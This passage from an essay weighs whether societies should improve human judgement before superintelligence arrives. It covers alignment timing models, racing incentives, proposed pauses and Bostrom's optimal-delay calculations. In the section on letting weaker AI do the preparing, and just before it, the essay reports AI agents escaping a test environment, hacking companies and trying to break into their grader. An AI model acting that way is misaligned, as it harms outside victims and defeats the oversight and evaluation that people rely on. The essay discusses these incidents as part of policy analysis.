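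In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he is more hopeful. Like Dai, he expects cleverer people to see the danger sooner. He adds that developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people obviously more able than themselves. That may be true of some developers. But the experiments on myside bias suggest that clever people are no less likely than others to favour their own side, and someone with a fortune invested in AI has a strong reason to find the warnings unconvincing.

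### When alignment catches up

Bostrom replies that capability research and alignment research depend on different things. More capable AI needs faster and cheaper computers as well as good ideas, and cleverer researchers can't do much to speed up the building of chip factories, whereas alignment depends more on insight. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, writing that more computing power makes AI easier to build, even for people who don't understand it, but that there was no obvious reason it would make AI safe.

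Suppose, as a simple model, that at the present rate researchers would build superintelligence in 20 years, with half of the progress coming from hardware and half from thought. If alignment needs 24 years of thought, it would be four years late. If everyone thought 1.5 times as fast, hardware would still contribute 0.5 years' worth of progress each year, but thought would contribute 0.75, so superintelligence would arrive in 20 / 1.25 = 16 years. Alignment would also take 24 / 1.5 = 16 years, and so would be ready just in time.

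Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumptions | Superintelligence arrives (years) | Alignment is ready (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No amplification | 20 | 24 |
| Thought 1.5 times as fast, half of capability from hardware | 16 | 16 |
| Thought 1.5 times as fast, all of capability from thought | 13.3 | 16 |
| Capability thought 1.5 times as fast, alignment thought only 1.25 times, half of capability from hardware | 16 | 19.2 |
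| Thought 1.5 times as fast, half of capability from hardware, last quarter of alignment work needs the finished system | 16 | 20 |

More generally, let *h* be the share of capability progress that comes from hardware and *k* the speed of thought compared with today. Alignment is ready in time if

*24/k ≤ 20 / [h + (1 − h)k]*

If hardware contributes half of AI progress (*h* = 1/2), people would have to think at least 1.5 times as fast (*k* ≥ 1.5), and if it contributes a quarter, at least three times as fast. If it contributes a sixth or less, no increase in speed is enough, because capabilities and alignment research accelerate almost equally and alignment started with more to do.

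A 50% increase is a large one to expect from methods that work on adults. The consultants who used GPT-4 worked about 25% faster on tasks that suited it. If researchers in both fields gained that much and half of capability progress came from hardware, alignment would be about 1.4 years late instead of four.

Whether a shorter delay helps depends on what happens in the meantime. If developers would wait two years before switching on a finished system but not four, even a modest gain could decide the outcome. But if they switch it on immediately and the first mistake is fatal, a delay of 1.4 years is as bad as one of four.

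The last row of the table is the most discouraging. *HIA and X-risk part 2* includes the argument that the important alignment problems will mostly appear only in AI with full human-level abilities. If so, some of the research can't begin until the dangerous system exists, and faster thinking can't finish alignment before then. This probably isn't true of every problem, since researchers have already found and reduced flattery in ordinary chatbots. But nobody knows how much of the remaining work can also be done on weaker systems.

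The share of capability progress that comes from hardware is also uncertain and differs between kinds of research. tsvibt distinguishes "Red" research, which applies proven ideas in very large training runs, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas and often needs only an ordinary computer. Bostrom's reply fits Red research well. But amplification would speed up Blue research much more. Governments can detect a large data centre, but they would have trouble finding Blue research.

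According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI able to replace human researchers would compress decades of progress into years or months. Developers could then get more research done by running more copies of the AI, and could assign those copies to either kind of research. The outcome would depend more on how companies divide their computing power between the two than on how clever people are.

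### Which methods spill over least

Drugs, genetic selection and general-purpose AI assistants improve work of every kind, so all the objections above apply to them. Methods that help people decide what to do, without making them better at designing AI, should be less risky.

Better forecasting has mixed effects on safety. A good estimate of when AI will be able to break into computer networks helps a government prepare, but it also helps investors decide where to put their money. The effect depends largely on which questions are asked. A subsidised market on which training method will produce the most capable model would work like Hanson's neutrino market and speed up capability research. A market on whether a safety test will miss a dangerous flaw would mostly help people who want the answer for safety reasons. Since the sponsor chooses the questions, forecasting is easier to direct towards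 safety than a general increase in ability.

Tools for finding agreement between opponents seem to have the least spillover. A consultation on Polis might help a divided public settle on rules for AI, and would teach engineers almost nothing about building it. However, opponents might also agree that their country should build AI faster. Rival governments may already agree that an accident would be terrible without trusting each other to keep a promise, and Polis can't show them what is happening inside a foreign laboratory.

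So the safest methods also have the least direct effect on alignment research. If superintelligence is dangerous because of a shortage of insight, only a large increase in ability is likely to help much, and that would also make people better at building AI. Better forecasts and agreements could help without making anyone a better AI engineer if the danger comes mostly from conflict and haste.

### Which technology should come first

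Bostrom's general principle, differential technological development, is to speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order. He assumes that people will eventually develop most useful technologies unless progress stops altogether, but can still influence the order. For example, a vaccine is worth much more if it exists before a laboratory creates the virus. Muehlhauser and Salamon extended the principle to ideas and argued that work on AI safety should advance faster than work on AI capability.

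Yudkowsky pointed out that one group can accelerate a helpful technology by itself, while slowing a dangerous one takes the cooperation of most of the people involved, and stopping it takes nearly everyone. This favours amplification, since a single laboratory could make progress on it. But amplification isn't necessarily protective. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction of the book, lists slower cognitive enhancement as a policy to consider alongside slower superintelligence.

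The principle can even support building superintelligence early. In version 2.1 of the Transhumanist FAQ, Bostrom (2003) described molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom and might use self-copying machines. He preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could reduce the risks from nanotechnology and other inventions. He gives the same order in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. In a passage quoted in a reader's summary of the book, he explains that a superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than people and better recognise when a new technology calls for precautions.

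Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of destroying humanity if it comes first, but only 2% if a friendly superintelligence is there to manage it, and that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of its own. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If superintelligence comes first, it is 0.8 × 0.98, or about 78%.

This comparison assumes that the risk from superintelligence stays at 20% however long people have to prepare. If the extra years of preparation reduce it to 10%, nanotechnology first gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, which is the better order. With these invented figures, the two orders are equally good when preparation reduces the risk to about 13%. (Waiting also has other costs, which the example leaves out.)

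Preparing first conflicts with the FAQ's order, superintelligence before nanotechnology, only if improving people's judgement delays superintelligence so long that nanotechnology arrives first. In 2003 many transhumanists thought nanotechnology might be close. AI has since advanced much faster than self-copying machines, so nanotechnology is now a weaker reason to hurry, although engineered viruses could replace it in the argument.

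### Rivals who understand the danger

Vinge worried that competition would drive people to build superintelligence even if they understood the danger perfectly. Suppose two companies must each choose whether to wait until their AI is safe or rush it out. Winning the race is worth 100 to a company, losing is worth nothing, and a disaster is worth −100 to each. If there is no disaster, a company that rushes alone wins, and companies that make the same choice have an even chance of winning. The risk of disaster is zero if both wait, and otherwise 20% or 40%. The table gives the average result for one of the companies.

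| What the companies do | 20% risk | 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 | 50 |
| It rushes and its rival waits | 60 | 20 |
| It waits and its rival rushes | −20 | −40 |
| Both rush | 20 | −10 |

With a 20% risk, each company does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 20 instead of 50, even though they know the risk exactly. With a 40% risk, a company should wait if it expects its rival to wait, and rush if it expects its rival to rush. The incentives change at 25%. Accurate forecasts could therefore make an agreement to wait possible if the companies had underestimated a risk above that level, but they would restart the race if the companies had overestimated a risk below it. To make the companies wait in that second case, somebody would have to change the payoffs, for example by fining a company that rushes.

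Knowing more about a rival can also be harmful. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between several teams and found that the danger increased as teams learned more about one another's abilities. A team that knows a competitor is close behind has more reason to neglect safety. A public market where people bet on which company will build superintelligence first would give the teams this kind of information.

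Between states, knowledge of a rival's progress might instead encourage restraint. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and countries that expected this would be less likely to try. This works only if governments can tell such a project from an ordinary one. A government with poor judgement might overlook a real threat, or attack a harmless data centre and start a war.

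Political attention to AI risk also rises and falls for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices became prominent when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that a backlash followed. He thinks that by 2025 and 2026, AI's opportunities rather than its risks were driving many political decisions. Amodei's company competes to build advanced AI, so he isn't a neutral observer. But if he is right, a government may have an accurate forecast of the danger and still find that voters have lost interest by the time it needs their support.

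## Whether there is time to prepare, and what waiting costs

Some of the methods need more than twenty years, and voters are more likely to stay interested for two years than for twenty. Nobody knows how much time there is to prepare. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that those companies think they could be close to automating AI research. But tsvibt takes seriously the view that advanced AI is still many decades away. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works through cases in which superintelligence becomes possible immediately or in 5, 10 or 20 years.

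The table uses two of Bostrom's intervals, 5 and 20 years from now, and adds 40 years for the slow view. Some of the starting dates are rough estimates.

| Method | When it could start to help | Superintelligence in 2031 | In 2046 | In 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets and AI forecasters | Now | In time | In time | In time |
| Community Notes and Polis | Now | In time | In time | In time |
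| AI assistants | Now | In time | In time | In time |
| Short courses on bias or forecasting | Within months | In time | In time | In time |
| Decision markets in government | Unknown | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Implants that make healthy people cleverer | Unknown | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Longer compulsory schooling | 2030s for voters, 2050s for most leaders | Too late | Partly in time | In time |
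| Choosing among embryos | About 2050 | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Repeated embryo selection | About 2060, if the laboratory steps work | Too late | Too late | Possibly in time |

The entries in the 2031 column would be the same for 2028. Even 20 years is too short for embryo selection, because a child conceived today would be 19 in 2046. Wei Dai's plan to raise a generation of exceptional researchers therefore needs either slow progress in AI or a very long delay.

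Calling a method "in time" means that people could use it, whether or not it would influence anyone. Community Notes still shows the public only a small share of the notes that volunteers write. American intelligence agencies ran an accurate prediction market for ten years and then closed it. Under the fast forecast, institutions willing to rely on such methods are scarcer than the methods themselves.

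People have proposed two ways to gain time. One is to slow AI development, and the other is to use today's AI to speed up preparation.

### Slowing AI down

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a short statement on superintelligence. Its signers, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They did not propose how to use the time gained. But their second condition comes close to the preparation-first claim, because the ban would last until the public, as well as the experts, had decided.

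The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", was more cautious. As Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signers asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI in case that becomes necessary, but not to slow it yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes them as saying they would use the time gained to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

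A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against each new level of ability.

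In September the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explained that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or pursue a plan, so studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he would use the time for testing and for research into what happens inside models. He mentioned public debate as a further benefit.

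If Amodei is right about 2023, people could not have done much of the technical preparation early, however wise they were. That doesn't apply to public consultations or forecasting courses, which work just as well before powerful AI exists.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the more specific proposal he made on 30 November, a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model. During that time the company could use the model for safety work but not to develop its successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and will try a 14-day waiting period.

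In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He supposed there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous abilities. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

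Other critics want much more time. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that learning to align superintelligence with high confidence will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

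A delay of a year or two would be enough to train thousands of officials, pay for markets on policy questions and hold a national consultation. Embryo selection needs far more time. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2031, developers would have to wait about 19 years for the first selected children to start work. Of these proposals, only the open-ended ones and perhaps Lifland's could last that long. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty with no end date, are the only proposers who say they would use the time to create smarter people.

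### The case against slowing

Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Governments have shown little enthusiasm even for his milder plan. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep America dominant.

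Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the AI race is dangerous but asks why the industry should set its pace. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. A rule that slows everyone equally would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. This is a good reason for someone else to write the rule, but it doesn't show that AI development should go faster.

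Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Work could move into secret or military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, and a well-designed agreement could avoid some of them. For example, limiting chips as well as training would reduce any sudden leap afterwards, but it would need more inspectors, with more power over what people do with computers.

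### Letting weaker AI do the preparing

Forethought's researchers would rather speed up the preparation. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even when models are good enough to support a useful application, somebody still has to collect the data, build the product and persuade people to use it. Much of that work can start early. If AI is about to make years of progress in months, having a good forecasting or negotiating tool even slightly sooner could matter a great deal.

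This plan suits a short timeline better than embryo selection does. Children take the same time to grow up however fast AI advances, but AI tools will probably improve sooner if superintelligence is coming sooner.

A model that can help with treaties and safety tests can also help build its successor. Amodei's waiting period is meant to separate the two uses by reserving each new model for safety work for two or three months. Companies might find it easy to cheat, because research that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful. The outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside AI companies would have to judge whether a project counted as safety work.

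AI advisers may also be wrong or dishonest, as the experiments on flattery and persuasion suggest. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents tried to break into the system that graded them. A government that asks agents like these whether the next model is safe has little reason to trust the answer. AI is more useful for work that people can check, such as tracing a claim to its source or finding contradictions in a draft treaty.

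There may also be very little time between the first really useful AI advisers and superintelligence. Suppose that preparing would take people four years, three for research and one for negotiation, and that four years of AI research remain before superintelligence. They would finish just in time. Now suppose that AI makes all research ten times faster but can't hurry the negotiators. Preparation takes 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 years, but superintelligence arrives in 0.4 years, so people are almost 11 months late. (This ignores the time needed to build more computers, which would give them longer.)

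Six waits of 60 to 90 days each would postpone superintelligence to between 1.4 and 1.9 years from now, and people would again be ready in time. So the two ways to gain time may work better together. AI can do little to speed up preparation that depends on people reaching agreement, unless something also slows AI research. Lifland doubts that even the research part of preparation would go so well, and calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety work "nebulous".

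### The price of a year

*Transhumanist Values* cites 150,000 deaths a day, or about 55 million a year. If superintelligence would have prevented all of them, a year's delay to prepare means 55 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, reducing the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. The delay therefore saves as many lives as it loses if it cuts that risk by 55/80 of a percentage point, or about 0.7 points.

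Bostrom now puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, and the world's population is about 8.3 billion. With these figures, a one-year delay must cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points.

In fact slightly less is enough, because the people who would have died during the year of waiting would have faced the risk from superintelligence too. If that risk is *p* now, and a share *d* of the population dies in a year, launching now saves a share 1 − *p* of the people alive today. Launching in a year at a lower risk *q* saves (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*). The two are equal when

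*p − q = (1 − p) × d / (1 − d)*

The delay needs to remove only 0.6 percentage points of risk if the risk starts at 20%, and less than 0.4 if it starts at 50%. A two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers a 10% risk to below about 8.6%. If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, his slowdown would easily meet this threshold.

The calculation counts lives, so it gives the death of a 90-year-old the same weight as the death of a child. That makes sense if superintelligence would cure ageing and give both of them centuries more life. But if it gave those who would have died this year only another ten years, while extinction would cost the average person forty, the delay would break even at about 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.75.

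It also leaves out some harms of waiting and some harms of going ahead. Illness and poverty would continue during the wait, and a war or an engineered virus could kill many people whom superintelligence might have protected. Going ahead could lead to futures that some people might think worse than death. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that rulers who controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, so a bad result might be worse than extinction. Waiting also does not reduce the risk by itself. Just as many people would die during a year in which nobody worked on alignment, and the delay might achieve nothing.

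### How long would be best?

Bostrom's 2026 paper extends this reasoning. He counts only people already alive and supposes they have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence they would have 1,400, because everyone's annual chance of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch immediately or never, launching would give people longer lives on average at any risk of extinction below 97%. If superintelligence raised their average remaining years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

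Waiting is also possible, and safety research should reduce the risk in the meantime. His formula for the best wait in years is

*t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

Here *p* is the risk at the start and *r* is how quickly research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is *m₀* before superintelligence and *m₁* after it. The formula finds the point at which another year of research no longer reduces the risk by enough to make up for the people who would die during that year. If the number in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted online gives these results, among others:

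| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A yearly fall of 10% is relative, for example from 20% to 18%. Waiting is pointless when safety research is very slow, unless the risk is enormous, and the wait doesn't need to be long when research is very fast.

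Bostrom's waits are too short because of one of his inputs. He sets the yearly death rate, *m₀*, at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the population a year, because most people alive today are far from old age. With 0.75% in the formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The correct wait is a little shorter than that, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but it is still many times longer than Bostrom's.

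Bostrom also considers a more realistic case in which safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test that system and use it as an assistant. In many versions of this model, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

This conflicts with preparing first, because hurrying would use up the years in which societies might improve their judgement. It also relies on developers to stop when they have most to gain by continuing. Bostrom notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, so none could pause for long without being overtaken. The burst of progress is also an assumption. In his example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, but nobody has measured that rate.

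### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's 2003 article "Astronomical Waste" reaches almost the opposite conclusion because it also counts people who have not been born. If humanity survives and settles other galaxies, vast numbers of people could live over billions of years. Every year of delay wastes some of that potential, but extinction would waste all of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

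If the future could last a billion years, 10 million years is 1% of it, and a one-year delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by one part in a billion. That is millions of times less than the 0.75 percentage points needed when counting only people alive now, and almost any useful preparation would reduce the risk by that much.

Bostrom has not said that he prefers the newer answer. He had planned to also cover future people in the 2026 paper, but left them out to keep it short and said that analysis might never get done. On LessWrong, readers objected that living people care about their children and about humanity's survival, so even a calculation for their benefit should include those concerns. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complicated moral view. He added that governments spend far more on the present population than on distant generations.

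Both points are reasonable, but a person can favour a longer wait without accepting astronomical numbers. If all future people together mattered only as much as the 8.3 billion now alive, extinction would be twice as bad as if only the living counted, and a year's delay would be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.37 percentage points. Anyone who gives the future more weight should accept a year's delay for an even smaller reduction.

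### A long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested a much longer period of preparation, which they call the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity should first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a very low level. People could then spend centuries or longer working out what kind of future would be best, and avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. Most people would carry on with their ordinary lives during this period.

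The long reflection differs from the preparation-first claim because it could in principle happen after someone builds superintelligence. A safe system might protect humanity and answer questions for as long as people needed to decide. But if the first superintelligence permanently pursued goals that its designers chose in a hurry, the reflection would come too late to change anything.

Hanson has strongly criticised the idea, arguing that stopping everyone from making irreversible changes would take something like a world government, and that people who had grown used to a regulated world might never agree to end it. A ban on superintelligence has the same problem on a smaller scale. Bostrom warns that governments might build an oppressive surveillance system to enforce one, or that a temporary ban might become permanent. Each new generation of leaders might be fairly young and healthy,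 and so have good personal reasons to leave the risk to the next.

Launching a superintelligence early could entrench bad rulers more firmly. Dictatorships have so far been vulnerable to the dictator's death and to soldiers who refuse orders. A ruler with one that cured ageing and commanded obedient machines might face neither problem. An early launch could also fix the values of ordinary people, as in Bostrom's example of a machine built in 1750 that preserved slavery.

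How a delay ends may therefore matter as much as how long it lasts. A fixed period, such as the 14 days Anthropic is trying, is harder to turn into a permanent ban, but it might end before anyone is ready. Amodei's proposed law would reduce that problem by letting an agency extend the initial 60 to 90 days. The October 2025 statement sets conditions instead of a date, so someone would have to decide when scientists agreed and the public approved. Whoever had the power to extend the delay or decide whether the conditions were met could prolong it for as long as it suited them, or treat a favoured company more leniently.
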